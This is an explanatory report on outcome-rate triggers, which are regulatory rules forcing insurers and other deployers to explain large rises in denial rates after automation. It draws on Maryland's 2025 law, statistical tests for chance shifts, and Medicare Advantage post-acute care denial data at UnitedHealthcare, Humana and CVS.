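# Outcome-rate triggers that require deployers to explain shifts after automation

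## How an outcome-rate trigger works

An outcome-rate trigger is a rule that requires an organisation to explain any large enough change in how often it denies, rejects, flags or harms people. The outcome rate is the share of cases that end in a given result, such as the share of loan applications that a bank turns down. Similar rules exist in insurance, employment law, banking and medicine, and several predate the current use of AI. Automation has given them a new use, because outsiders usually cannot tell why results change after software takes over decisions from people. The question is whether the change alone should require the organisation to explain it. For example, the US health insurer UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the insurer was automating parts of its review, according to the U.S. Senate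 Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

The main appeal of such a rule is that a regulator needs to know only how many cases an organisation decided and how they ended, and doesn't need access to the model. This helps because the deployer, the organisation using an automated system, has often bought it from a separate developer and may know little about how it works. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitoring software on the same principle. Their monitors assume only that an unknown decision system has a certain probabilistic structure, and after each decision they update an estimate of how biased the system has been so far.

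Working from results also spares a regulator the argument over whether software or a person really made a given decision. The Senate subcommittee called the insurers' denial data troubling in either case. Explaining a change may well require someone to look inside the model, but the rule puts that work on the deployer. (In AI safety the word "tripwire", which people also use for triggers like these, usually means something different: a dangerous capability that calls for strong safeguards once a model has it, as Karnofsky defined it in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024).)

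### The parts of a trigger

A Maryland rule has all the parts that a trigger needs. Section 15-10A-06 of the state's Insurance Article, as reproduced by the legal research site CounselStack, requires health insurers to report every quarter on their adverse decisions, which are findings that care is not medically necessary and will not be covered. If the number of an insurer's adverse decisions for one type of service has grown by 10% or more in the past calendar year, or by 25% or more in the past three, the insurer must also explain the growth to the state's Insurance Commissioner. The Commissioner may use what the insurer files as the basis for a formal examination. The rule specifies an outcome (the adverse decision), a unit (one insurer and one type of service), a baseline (earlier years) and a threshold (10% or 25%), as well as who must explain, to whom, and what may follow.

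A regulator worried about wrongful denials might prefer to track the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, because a reversal is some evidence of a mistake. But few people appeal. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Health Care Appeals & Grievance Law 2024 Report* (2025), appeals to the insurer amounted to 10.3% of adverse decisions in 2024, and insurers reversed 49.9% of the decisions that people contested. A trigger based on the overturn rate would therefore reflect only about a tenth of denials.

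The choice of unit matters because a total can hide large differences between services. Adverse decisions by Maryland insurers rose by 2.1% between 2023 and 2024, but those for mental health services rose by 149.5%, from 652 to 1,627. The Senate subcommittee found the same problem in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US public health programme for older people. In 2022 the insurer Humana denied requests for post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, at more than 16 times its overall denial rate. The subcommittee recommended that the federal agency in charge of Medicare collect these data for each service, because combined figures leave it unclear whether insurers are targeting particular kinds of care.

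Baselines can also mislead, especially when they come from an unusual year. Humana relaxed some of its approval requirements during the coronavirus emergency, and its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals was lower in 2021 than in 2019. A regulator who used 2021 as the baseline would therefore find a larger rise by 2022 than one who used 2019. A baseline that moves forward every year can miss slow growth, because each year's rise is small. Maryland's three-year test catches some of this growth. Denials that grow by 9% a year stay under the 10% line but pass 25% by the third year, while denials that grow by 7% a year pass neither line and nearly double in a decade.

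The Senate subcommittee proposed that the federal agency audit insurers whose data show "notable increases" in denial rates, but it set no numerical threshold. An insurer that knows the threshold in advance can manage its figures to stay below it. A word like "notable" makes that harder, but it also lets a regulator decide that no increase ever qualifies.

The subcommittee's proposal goes straight from the data to an audit. Maryland requires the insurer to explain the rise first, including any changes in medical management that contributed to it, any other known reasons, and what the insurer did to find the reason. Without that last requirement, an insurer could simply report that it knew of no reason.

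### Counts, rates and gaps

Maryland's rule uses the number of adverse decisions, not the rate, so growth alone can trigger it. An insurer that gains 10% more members and treats requests exactly as before will issue about 10% more denials and owe an explanation, while an insurer that is losing members can become stricter without reaching the threshold.

A rate corrects for volume, but whether a trigger fires can depend on the denominator. CVS, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, kept its denial rate for post-acute care relatively stable over the period the Senate subcommittee examined. Over the same period, its enrolment grew by roughly 40%, and it put 57.5% more post-acute requests through prior authorization, which requires an insurer to approve care before a patient receives it. If the denial rate had stayed exactly level, denials per member would have risen by about 12%, and a trigger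 on the denial rate would not have fired.

A denial rate can also rise when no patient is worse off. Suppose an insurer denies 100 of 1,000 requests and then stops requiring approval for 500 requests of a kind that it always granted. It now denies 100 of 500, so its denial rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, although the only change for patients is that some are spared the paperwork.

Maryland has begun to collect a ratio as well as counts. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Updates to Carrier Reporting Form for Adverse Decisions and Grievances* (2025) requires insurers to list the five zip codes with the highest ratio of adverse decisions to clean claims (roughly, bills complete enough to process). The ratio adjusts for volume, but it is not strictly a denial rate, because care refused in advance may never lead to a claim. The 10% and 25% thresholds still apply to the count.

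A threshold can also be relative or absolute. A denial rate that goes from 10% to 13% has risen by three percentage points, or 30% in relative terms. A rise from 1% to 1.3% is also a 30% increase, but it adds only 3 denials per 1,000 cases instead of 30. Maryland's thresholds are relative. Between 2023 and 2024, the state's home health denials rose exactly 10%, from 120 to 132, while pharmacy denials rose 2.8%, from 62,210 to 63,958. These are totals for all insurers, and the rule applies to each insurer separately. But if a single insurer had issued them all, it would have had to explain the 12 additional home health denials and could have ignored the 1,748 additional pharmacy denials. Large categories cross an absolute threshold constantly, while a small category can double without crossing it. A rule can address both problems by requiring both kinds of increase, for instance a 10% rise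 and at least 50 additional cases.

All these examples compare one period with another. A trigger can instead compare two groups in the same period, such as men and women who apply for the same job. The two designs detect different problems. Suppose staff used to deny 10% of applicants in each of two equally large groups, and the software that replaced them denies 14% of one group and 6% of the other. The overall rate is still 10%, so only a comparison between the groups will reveal the shift. If the software instead denies 20% of both groups, there is no gap between them, and only a comparison with earlier years will reveal the change. A rule about gaps needs no records from before the automation, but a gap is weaker evidence about what the software changed, because it may have existed for years under human decision-makers.

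### Telling a shift from chance

Rates move by chance even when nothing about the decisions has changed. A standard way to judge whether a difference is too large to put down to chance is the two-proportion test, which Emory University's *Hypothesis Tests for Proportions (Two Samples)* sets out in this form:

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

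Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of cases in the two periods, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares denied, and $\bar{p}$ is the pooled share, or all denials divided by all cases. The test starts from the assumption that the true rate never changed, so both periods estimate the same rate and can be pooled. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, roughly the typical size of a chance difference, so z is the number of standard errors between the two rates. If the true rate hasn't changed, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so statisticians call a value outside that range significant at the 5% level.

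Suppose denials rise from 10% to 13%, with 1,000 cases in each period. The pooled share is 11.5%, the standard error is about 0.0143, and z is 0.03 divided by 0.0143, or about 2.1, which is statistically significant. With 200 cases in each period, the standard error grows to about 0.032 and z falls to about 0.9, a difference that chance could easily produce.

When the number of cases is very large, even a trivial change can pass a test against chance. With 100,000 cases in each period, a rise from 10% to 10.3% gives a z of about 2.2, and few people would want a formal inquiry into that. A sensible trigger therefore needs a minimum size of change as well as a test against chance. Maryland's rule has only the minimum size. Two yearly counts of around 120 will quite often differ by a dozen or more by chance, so the home health increase may be due to chance too.

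A trigger gives a false alarm when it fires on a change due to chance alone. It misses a shift when a real change does not set it off, which is very common when there are few cases. If the true denial rate rises from 10% to 13%, the test above has about a 56% chance of detecting the rise with 1,000 cases in each period, and about a 15% chance with 200. An 80% chance requires nearly 1,800 cases in each period. Staying under the threshold therefore does not show that nothing changed. *Funnel plots, performance variation and the Myocardial Infarction National Audit Project 2003–2004*, a study of heart attack care, similarly notes that a hospital within the statistical limits may still be underperforming, either by too little to detect or because other factors mask the problem.

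Tightening the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed shifts, and loosening it does the reverse. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* points out that hospitals must investigate every alarm, so false ones take up the time of both the investigators and the hospitals under investigation. It suggests a false alarm probability of 5% as a reasonable choice for most situations, meaning that a hospital whose care has not worsened has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. The share of alarms that are false can be higher than 5%, because real deteriorations may be rare. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that chance alone could explain about one in five of the English hospital alerts it examined, even though the system used high thresholds to limit false alarms.

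False alarms also become more likely as a regulator makes more comparisons. A regulator who watches 100 categories at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. If the categories are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. Checking one category repeatedly has a similar effect. Four independent quarterly checks give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in the year. The simplest remedy is a stricter cut-off. Dividing the 5% among 100 categories raises the cut-off for z from 1.96 to about 3.5, and the rise from 10% to 13% in 1,000 cases is then no longer significant.

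Less blunt methods include some of the monitors that Henzinger and colleagues built, which have error bounds that hold at every point in time at once and so allow constant checking. English hospital monitoring uses cumulative-sum charts, which add up small departures from the expected rate as cases arrive. How strict a trigger needs to be also depends on its consequences. A rule that imposes a fine should produce very few false alarms, but more are acceptable if the rule only requires a written explanation, provided that the explanation takes little work when there is little to explain.

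### What a shift can mean

Even a shift that is clearly larger than chance has several possible causes, so a trigger starts an inquiry but does not establish fault. The software may be making mistakes, such as misreading medical records, or management may have decided to be stricter, with or without software. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions for its reviewers on requests for that kind of care. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had no evidence of how much Humana was using automation to deny requests.

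The cases themselves may also have changed. Suppose an insurer denies 5% of simple requests and 25% of complex ones. If a quarter of its requests are complex, its overall denial rate is 10%. If the complex share rises to two fifths, the overall rate rises to 13%, although the insurer treats each type of request as it did before. Such a mix shift can also hide a change in how an insurer decides, if it becomes stricter while the requests it receives become simpler. Public behaviour can affect rates too. Complaints to the Maryland Insurance Administration about insurers' decisions rose by 19.8% in 2024, but the agency had also increased its efforts to tell people that they could complain, and it said the exact cause was difficult to determine. To separate the effect of automation from other changes, an investigator needs a comparison group of similar cases or organisations that the automation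 did not affect, as in the difference-in-differences method.

Outcome rates may also shift because the new system is more accurate than the old one. When UnitedHealthcare tested an automated authorization model in early 2021, the denial rate went up, and an internal committee attributed the increase in its minutes to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". That explanation may have been correct, but the denial rate would also have risen if the model had been wrongly rejecting sound requests. Determining which was true would take a review of the denied cases, ideally by clinicians who did not know what the model had decided.

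## UnitedHealthcare's post-acute care denials, 2019 to 2022

People on Medicare, the US public health programme for older people, can choose traditional Medicare, in which the government pays hospitals and doctors directly, or a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer receives a fixed payment per member and must cover the same basic benefits. By 2023 more than 30 million people, over half of those eligible, were in Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS together enrolled 58% of those members, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Because the payment is fixed, insurers have a reason to limit spending on care. Medicare Advantage insurers commonly require prior authorization for expensive services, while traditional Medicare mostly reviews bills after treatment.

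Post-acute care includes short-term nursing and therapy in skilled nursing facilities after a hospital stay, more intensive therapy in inpatient rehabilitation facilities, and weeks of treatment for critically ill people in long-term acute care hospitals. In 2023 traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a long-term hospital stay, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). A month of nursing visits at home cost about $1,900 in 2022, so an insurer saves a great deal when a patient goes home instead. The coverage criteria also leave room for judgement, for example on whether an illness is "complex enough" to need further hospital care.

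### The rise, and the total that hid it

In May 2023 the Senate subcommittee began asking the three insurers for internal documents and yearly figures on prior authorization. The rates below are for initial denials, including any that the insurer later reversed on appeal.

| UnitedHealthcare's denial rate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
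| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |

Multiplying these rates by the number of requests gives about 22,000 denials in 2019 and about 74,500 in 2022. The 27% growth in requests accounts for only a small part of the increase. If UnitedHealthcare had kept its 2019 rate for each type of facility, it would have issued about 28,600 denials in 2022, about 46,000 fewer than it did.

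The rise is too large to be due to chance, because even the smallest category had more than 7,000 requests a year. A shift between types of facility cannot explain it either, since skilled nursing made up 84% of requests in 2019 and 83% in 2022. The patients within each category may still have changed. The subcommittee found no sign that members' need for post-acute care had fallen, but its evidence was about members in general, not the patients whose doctors made these requests.

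Almost none of this showed in the company's overall denial rate, which rose from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. That is a relative increase of 4%, too small to set off even a 10% trigger. Post-acute requests are a small share of all requests, so even a large change in their denial rate barely moves the total. If they made up 2% of requests, for example, a rise of 14 percentage points in their denial rate would add less than 0.3 points to the overall rate. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare, required insurers to report only totals at the time, so the rise would not have been visible in its figures.

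Home health care requests may have further hidden the rise. UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many of them in 2022 as in 2021, partly because it had started to require approval in places where it previously had not. The share it denied fell over the period. If that share was below the company's average, the additional requests lowered the overall denial rate while post-acute denials raised it.

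A combined denial rate can also stay nearly level when the rate for each type of facility falls. In 2020, when Humana suspended some approval requirements during the pandemic, its denial rate fell by a quarter to two fifths for each type of facility. Its combined post-acute rate hardly changed, because the number of skilled nursing requests, which it rarely denied, had fallen sharply.

### What the documents show about automation

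UnitedHealthcare set up a committee in early 2021 to oversee its approval requirements, and in March the members heard about a model that would approve some requests automatically and set the rest aside for staff to review. Among other factors, the model weighed how often the company already denied a service and how much it would save by approving a request without human labour. In April the committee heard that denials had gone up in the test described earlier. According to the minutes, this was because the original reviewers had missed evidence. In May members worried about the cost of more manual reviews in the Medicare Advantage division, but they tentatively approved the model.

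The evidence does not show that software itself was denying care. The Senate subcommittee notes that the minutes indicate only that clinicians who used the model denied requests more often, not that the model took denials away from clinicians. All three insurers said that their automated tools could approve requests but that only people could deny them. The denial rate can still rise under such a rule, because software can direct reviewers towards reasons to refuse or change which cases they examine closely.

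The same spring, UnitedHealthcare announced that it was moving post-acute care for its Medicare Advantage members to naviHealth, a contractor that handles such requests for several insurers. UnitedHealthcare's sister company Optum had bought naviHealth in May 2020. naviHealth became Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'*. In 2022, the first full year under naviHealth, the skilled nursing denial rate reached 12.6%.

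naviHealth's best-known tool is nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how much care a patient will need from the records of similar patients. In one case from 2019, a naviHealth document projected a stay of 16.6 days in a skilled nursing facility, and the patient's lawyer said that the denial came on day 17. That case concerned how long a stay should last, whereas the rates in the table concern whether a patient is admitted at all. Whether the algorithm also influenced admissions is in dispute. A presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator using it to determine the best placement while the patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions, but the news outlet STAT had reported that naviHealth did use it for that purpose. A class action over the algorithm, filed in 2023, was still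 pending in June 2026, when Snowbeck (2026), in *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*, reported the company's position that medical directors make the coverage decisions.

The timing only partly fits automation as the cause. The skilled nursing denial rate nearly tripled in 2020, before the committee considered the model and before UnitedHealthcare moved the work to naviHealth. Rates for the other two types of facility fell slightly that year, then rose steeply in 2021 and 2022. Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show whether automation caused the rise.

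### The insurers' replies

A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that the subcommittee's report mischaracterised the company's clinical practices and ignored CMS criteria "demanding greater scrutiny around post-acute care". CVS objected that many of the documents were outdated or were drafts that did not reflect final decisions, and pointed to a perfect score on a recent federal audit. Humana called the work "a partisan report laden with errors and misleading claims". It said staff of Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who led the inquiry, had declined to correct errors the company identified after seeing heavily redacted excerpts.

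The majority staff wrote the report without the Republican members, and some of its inferences about motive rest on isolated emails and slides. The denial rates are better supported, because the insurers supplied the data and none of the three replies identified an incorrect rate. UnitedHealthcare's argument about greater scrutiny is a reasonable defence of a high denial rate, but it explains a rising one less well, since the admission criteria had not changed much since 2019, apart from temporary relaxations during the pandemic. A trigger based on the increase would have required the company to explain what it was doing in 2022 that it had not done in 2019.

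### When a trigger would have fired

The Senate subcommittee suggested that CMS set how large a year-to-year increase in denial rates would trigger a new type of focused audit, and assign more physician reviewers to those audits. Part of its reasoning was that the criteria for post-acute care are so open to interpretation that an auditor can often recognise a wrongful denial only by reading the file closely, which CMS cannot do for millions of requests. The table below applies thresholds of 10%, 25% and 50% to the relative year-to-year change in UnitedHealthcare's denial rates.

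| Denial rate | Change in 2020 | Change in 2021 | Change in 2022 | 10% fires | 25% fires | 50% fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All post-acute care | +25.3% | +49.5% | +39.3% | every year | every year | never |
| Skilled nursing | +193% | +78% | +73% | every year | every year | every year |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | −4% | +33% | +29% | 2021, 2022 | 2021, 2022 | never |
| Long-term hospitals | −5% | +36% | +21% | 2021, 2022 | 2021 | never |

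The combined denial rate would never have triggered the 50% threshold, because its largest annual rise was 49.5%, even though it reached 2.6 times its 2019 level by 2022. With the baseline fixed at 2019, the rate would have triggered the same threshold in 2021, when it was 87% above its 2019 level. The 2020 rise would have narrowly triggered the 25% threshold.

A relative threshold also stops working once a rate is very high. UnitedHealthcare denied 83.7% of long-term hospital requests in 2022. That rate could rise by at most 19% before reaching 100%, so a 25% trigger couldn't fire the following year. Measuring approvals avoids the problem. The share of requests that were not denied fell 47% from 2021 to 2022, from 30.8% to 16.3%, while the denial rate rose only 21%.

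A threshold also has to avoid flagging most insurers. The subcommittee's data allow 27 comparisons, covering three insurers, three types of facility and three year-to-year changes. A 10% threshold flags 13 of them, seven at UnitedHealthcare. A 25% threshold flags seven, six of them at UnitedHealthcare, and a 50% threshold flags three, all for UnitedHealthcare's skilled nursing denials. On these figures, a 25% threshold separates UnitedHealthcare, which had the steepest rises, from the other two insurers fairly well.

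The trigger does badly at Humana, though. It would have fired only once, for skilled nursing in 2022, when the denial rate rose by 29% to 6.3%, which was still below the 7.1% of 2019. It would have missed the rise in long-term hospital denials, which grew by 24% in 2021 and 24% again in 2022, or 54% in total, after the company trained reviewers on them. A second test over two or three years would have caught the long-term hospital increase, and a baseline from before the pandemic would have prevented the skilled nursing alarm.

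CMS could not have compared 2020 with 2019 until early 2021. If it had done so promptly, a question about skilled nursing denials would have reached UnitedHealthcare at about the time its committee was considering the model and the company was preparing to hand the work to naviHealth. The answer would have given regulators an account of the process before those changes. The public did not see the figures until October 2024.

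### The Inspector General's figures for 2024

In June 2026, the US health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) published two reports on requests handled in June 2024 by 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, which enrolled 86% of all members. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that the insurers denied 12% of skilled nursing requests overall, with individual rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%. naviHealth processed half of these requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers that reviewed requests in-house denied 11% and other contractors denied 9%. Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reported that naviHealth denied 73% of long-term hospital requests and 68% of inpatient rehabilitation requests.

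The gap between naviHealth and in-house reviewers does not isolate the effect of an algorithm. Insurers that hire naviHealth may have different members or stricter policies, and naviHealth's staff and training could matter as much as its software. One difference between patients was very large: insurers and their contractors denied 40% of skilled nursing requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of all others. Some insurers thought that these residents could return to their nursing homes and receive part-time skilled care there, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. (LeadingAge represents non-profit providers of care for older people, which have a stake in the outcome.)

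By June 2024, UnitedHealthcare's denial rates had mostly stopped rising. Its rate for skilled nursing went from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% in June 2024, while its rate for inpatient rehabilitation fell from 71% to 66% and its rate for long-term hospitals fell from 84% to 71%. One month is not strictly comparable with a full year, but a year-to-year trigger would probably not have fired at UnitedHealthcare by then, even though it was denying skilled nursing requests at about nine times its 2019 rate. Humana's skilled nursing denial rate, by contrast, had more than doubled from 6.3% to 13.5%, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. Comparing insurers can reveal a high rate that has stopped changing, which a trigger based on change cannot detect. UnitedHealthcare's 66% denial rate for inpatient rehabilitation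 was well above the 41% at the 16 smaller insurers.

Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to UnitedHealthcare about that gap in July 2026 (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). They requested "a detailed explanation" of why its denial rates differed from those of other insurers and why naviHealth denied so many nursing home residents, and gave the company two weeks to answer. They went beyond the evidence in suggesting that the burden on post-acute care had, "if anything, intensified", since two of UnitedHealthcare's three rates had fallen. Their letter is close to what a compelled explanation would look like, but it came from two senators who had read a report rather than from a standing rule.

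### Testing an explanation against appeals

Others can use the overturn rate to check the explanation in the 2021 minutes that the model had found evidence reviewers missed. If that is right, the additional denials are sound, and the overturn rate should stay level or fall as the denial rate rises. If the overturn rate rises too, the additional denials are probably weaker than the old ones. The same check works for other explanations an insurer might give, such as that its reviewers have become more consistent or that doctors are requesting care patients do not need.

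In January 2023 a UnitedHealthcare working group on post-acute care noted "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for all three types of facility. By June 2024 UnitedHealthcare was reversing 99.7% of the skilled nursing denials that people appealed. For the 19 insurers together, HHS OIG puts the overturn rate at 95% for skilled nursing denials and 97% for those that naviHealth issued. Healthcare Dive reports that UnitedHealthcare received 42% of the appeals, which implies that the other insurers reversed roughly 92% of theirs. These figures make it hard to argue that the denials came from more careful reading. They are weaker evidence about the 2021 test, which the subcommittee does not tie to post-acute care in particular, and no overturn rate from before the rise has been published for comparison.

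Patients and providers appealed only 18% of skilled nursing denials, and most people in Maryland did not appeal either. At the average rates, insurers would deny 120 of every 1,000 requests, face appeals on about 22 of those denials and reverse about 21. Nobody would re-examine the other 98. Even if every reversal marks a mistake, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 99%, if none were. People probably appeal the strongest cases more often, so the 95% reversal rate likely overstates the share of unappealed denials that were mistakes, but the data do not show by how much.

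Insurers may also reverse denials for reasons unrelated to whether the denials were correct. When an insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and if that reviewer disagrees, the plan's public star rating suffers. KFF points out that when few people appeal, an insurer may prefer to grant the appeals it receives. A 99.7% reversal rate looks more like the result of such a policy than of case-by-case review. If so, a regulator can learn little from it about the merits of each denial, though the policy would itself be worrying, since it would let an insurer refuse necessary care to anyone who does not appeal.

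The industry's main alternative explanation is paperwork. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, said the Inspector General had left out denials caused by missing documents and other administrative problems, Becker's Payer Issues reported. When a doctor sends a missing record with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to refuse at first and to approve later. Requests took five to six days longer on average after an initial denial, and that delay still harms the patient, but the remedy would be better forms rather than different medical judgement.

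A low overturn rate is not reassuring by itself either. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Those rates could mean that their first decisions were better, or that they defend denials harder when a stay costs more. An insurer can also lower the rate without making fewer mistakes. In late 2022 the UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to lead to an appeal, so that staff could reach "the correct decision early in the process". If the company had taken extra care only with those cases, its overturn rate would have fallen, but patients unlikely to appeal would have been no better off.

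Having physicians read a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, is a more reliable check than the overturn rate. HHS OIG did this for denials from 2019 and found that 13% of them had met Medicare's coverage rules. Healthcare Dive reported that OIG accepts that the 2024 data cannot show which denials were inappropriate. According to LeadingAge, OIG plans to examine a sample of post-acute case files. An overturn rate can help decide where to draw such a sample.

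### The data that CMS plans to collect

HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor, and find out why denial rates vary so much. It also asked CMS to fix problems in the first review of skilled nursing requests. CMS did not explicitly agree or disagree with the recommendations. Those on collecting the data and on the variation in denial rates for long-term hospitals and rehabilitation remained open on HHS OIG's tracker, with an update expected on December 7, 2026.

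CMS had already proposed a data collection of this kind in August 2024. It had earlier resisted, saying that so much detail could be overwhelming. The final version, approved in September 2025, applied to every Medicare Advantage plan but had no start year, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Shifts MA Data Collection Initiative to a Voluntary Pilot*. That December, CMS made the first stage voluntary. *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (Mulcahy, 2025), a memo from a CMS director to insurers, set out a pilot for 2026, with the first data due late that year and all plans expected to join in 2027. The American Hospital Association's *CMS requests comments on MA service level data collection for initial determinations* (2025) reported that CMS intended to use the data to strengthen its audits. CMS has not announced a threshold that would trigger an audit.

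The collection would address several of the problems above. Each quarter, plans would file a record of every decision, with the service, the outcome and the main reason for any denial. A regulator could track skilled nursing separately and exclude denials for paperwork. Appeals would include the original case number, so CMS could calculate overturn rates for any service or denial reason. Each record would also state the reviewer's qualifications and whether the plan applied its own coverage criteria.

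Publication is less certain. In its response to public comments, CMS said only that it "will consider ways to publicize the data", and KFF does not expect the figures to be available for several years. A separate federal rule required insurers to release some prior authorization figures in 2026, and denial rates ranged from 2% to 25% (Hughes 2026, *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*). That rule does not require a breakdown by service, so a rise like UnitedHealthcare's could also be hidden in those totals.

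Insurers are also changing which services need prior approval, which will make denial rates harder to compare with any baseline. UnitedHealthcare announced in May 2026 that it was dropping prior approval for 30% of the services that had required it. If it nearly always approved those services, its overall denial rate will rise for that reason alone. CMS could use the new records to adjust for this by comparing only the services that still need approval. The records would be less useful for studying automation, because plans must state whether an outside vendor took part in a decision, but not which vendor or whether software played any role.

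## Maryland's 2025 law on rising insurance denials

CMS has not announced a threshold for its audits, but Maryland set thresholds for its insurers in 2025. Governor Wes Moore approved the law, House Bill 848, on May 20, and its trigger took effect on October 1, according to the enacted text (Maryland General Assembly, *Health Insurance*, 2025).

A health insurer (the law says "carrier") must explain any increase in its denials of one type of service of at least 10% in one year or 25% in three years. The explanation goes in the report that every carrier already files each quarter, and the Insurance Commissioner can use it as grounds for an examination, an official inspection of the company.

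The law has limited reach because the Commissioner's agency, the Maryland Insurance Administration, regulates only fully insured plans, in which the insurer bears the cost of claims. Many employers instead pay their workers' claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Fully insured plans covered about 17.4% of Marylanders under 65 in 2024, down from 42.8% in 1998, according to the agency's *Health Care Appeals & Grievance Law 2024 Report* (2025). The agency also has no authority over Medicare plans, so the trigger would not have applied to UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials.

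The legislature made small but useful changes to the bill. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2025) describes the original version, which applied to growth of "more than 10%" and required the carrier to report only changes in medical management and other known reasons. Amendments changed the threshold to "10% or more" and required carriers to also describe their search for a reason. According to the same note, the agency was expected to absorb any cost within its existing budget, so the legislature did not plan for extra staff to read the explanations.

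### The thresholds and the 2024 counts

The agency's figures for 2023 and 2024 make it possible to compare the 10% threshold with what chance alone would produce. The two-proportion test described earlier needs the number of requests, which carriers do not have to report. A simpler test needs only the two counts:

$$z = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{\sqrt{c_1 + c_2}}$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the numbers of denials in the first and second year. The test assumes that denials are independent of each other and that carriers handled about the same amount of business in both years. A yearly count then typically varies by about its own square root, and the difference between two counts by about the square root of their sum. As before, a value outside −1.96 to 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

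The table applies the test to statewide totals, but the law applies it to each carrier separately. The rows show how the threshold works, so they can't be used to tell which carriers owed an explanation.

| Type of service | 2023 | 2024 | Change | z | Meets 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 652 | 1,627 | +149.5% | 20.4 | yes |
| Skilled nursing | 135 | 238 | +76.3% | 5.3 | yes |
| Physical, occupational and speech therapy | 3,630 | 4,565 | +25.8% | 10.3 | yes |
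| Inpatient hospital | 1,539 | 1,786 | +16.0% | 4.3 | yes |
| Home health | 120 | 132 | +10.0% | 0.8 | yes |
| Physician services | 4,449 | 4,605 | +3.5% | 1.6 | no |
| Pharmacy | 62,210 | 63,958 | +2.8% | 4.9 | no |

Home health meets the threshold exactly, but would not have met it under the bill's original wording. Chance could easily produce its z of 0.8. Pharmacy's rise is far below 10%, but if the assumptions hold, chance would almost never produce its z of 4.9. Mental health passes both tests by a wide margin.

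The pharmacy result depends more on the assumptions than the mental health result does. Denials are often not independent, because one change to a drug's coverage criteria can produce hundreds of them at once. If pharmacy denials came in batches of ten, chance differences would be about three times as large and z would fall to about 1.6. A 2.8% increase in the number of prescriptions needing approval would also explain the whole rise. The test therefore can't show that carriers became stricter about drugs, but the pharmacy data does show that a percentage threshold and a test against chance can give opposite results.

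### One carrier at a time

The agency's yearly report gives figures by carrier only for 2024, but these are enough to show that two carriers crossed the law's threshold. CareFirst BlueChoice issued 1,077 mental health denials in 2024, while all carriers together issued 652 in 2023, so BlueChoice's count must have grown by at least 65%. Cigna Health and Life issued 4,173 therapy denials in 2024, against a statewide total of 3,630 in 2023, so its count must have grown by roughly 15% or more. Both inferences assume that the two years' figures cover the same carriers and count denials the same way. For a report filed in the last months of 2025, the preceding calendar year was 2024, so on a plain reading of the law, both companies had to explain the increases to the Commissioner almost as soon as it took effect.

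Appeals would have given little warning about BlueChoice, which received ten over mental health in 2024. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, with 344 denials, received 100. Only the count of denials was likely to draw a regulator's attention.

For most carriers, though, the counts are too small for a percentage change to be informative. In 2024, 36 carriers issued denials, in 160 combinations of carrier and type of service. In 50 of these the carrier issued ten denials or fewer, so one more denial would be a rise of at least 10%. A carrier that issues around 50 denials a year and changes nothing has roughly a 30% chance of meeting the threshold the next year. With 1,000 denials a year, the chance is under 2%. A 10% rise is significant at the 5% level only with about 800 denials or more, and only 19 of the 160 combinations had that many.

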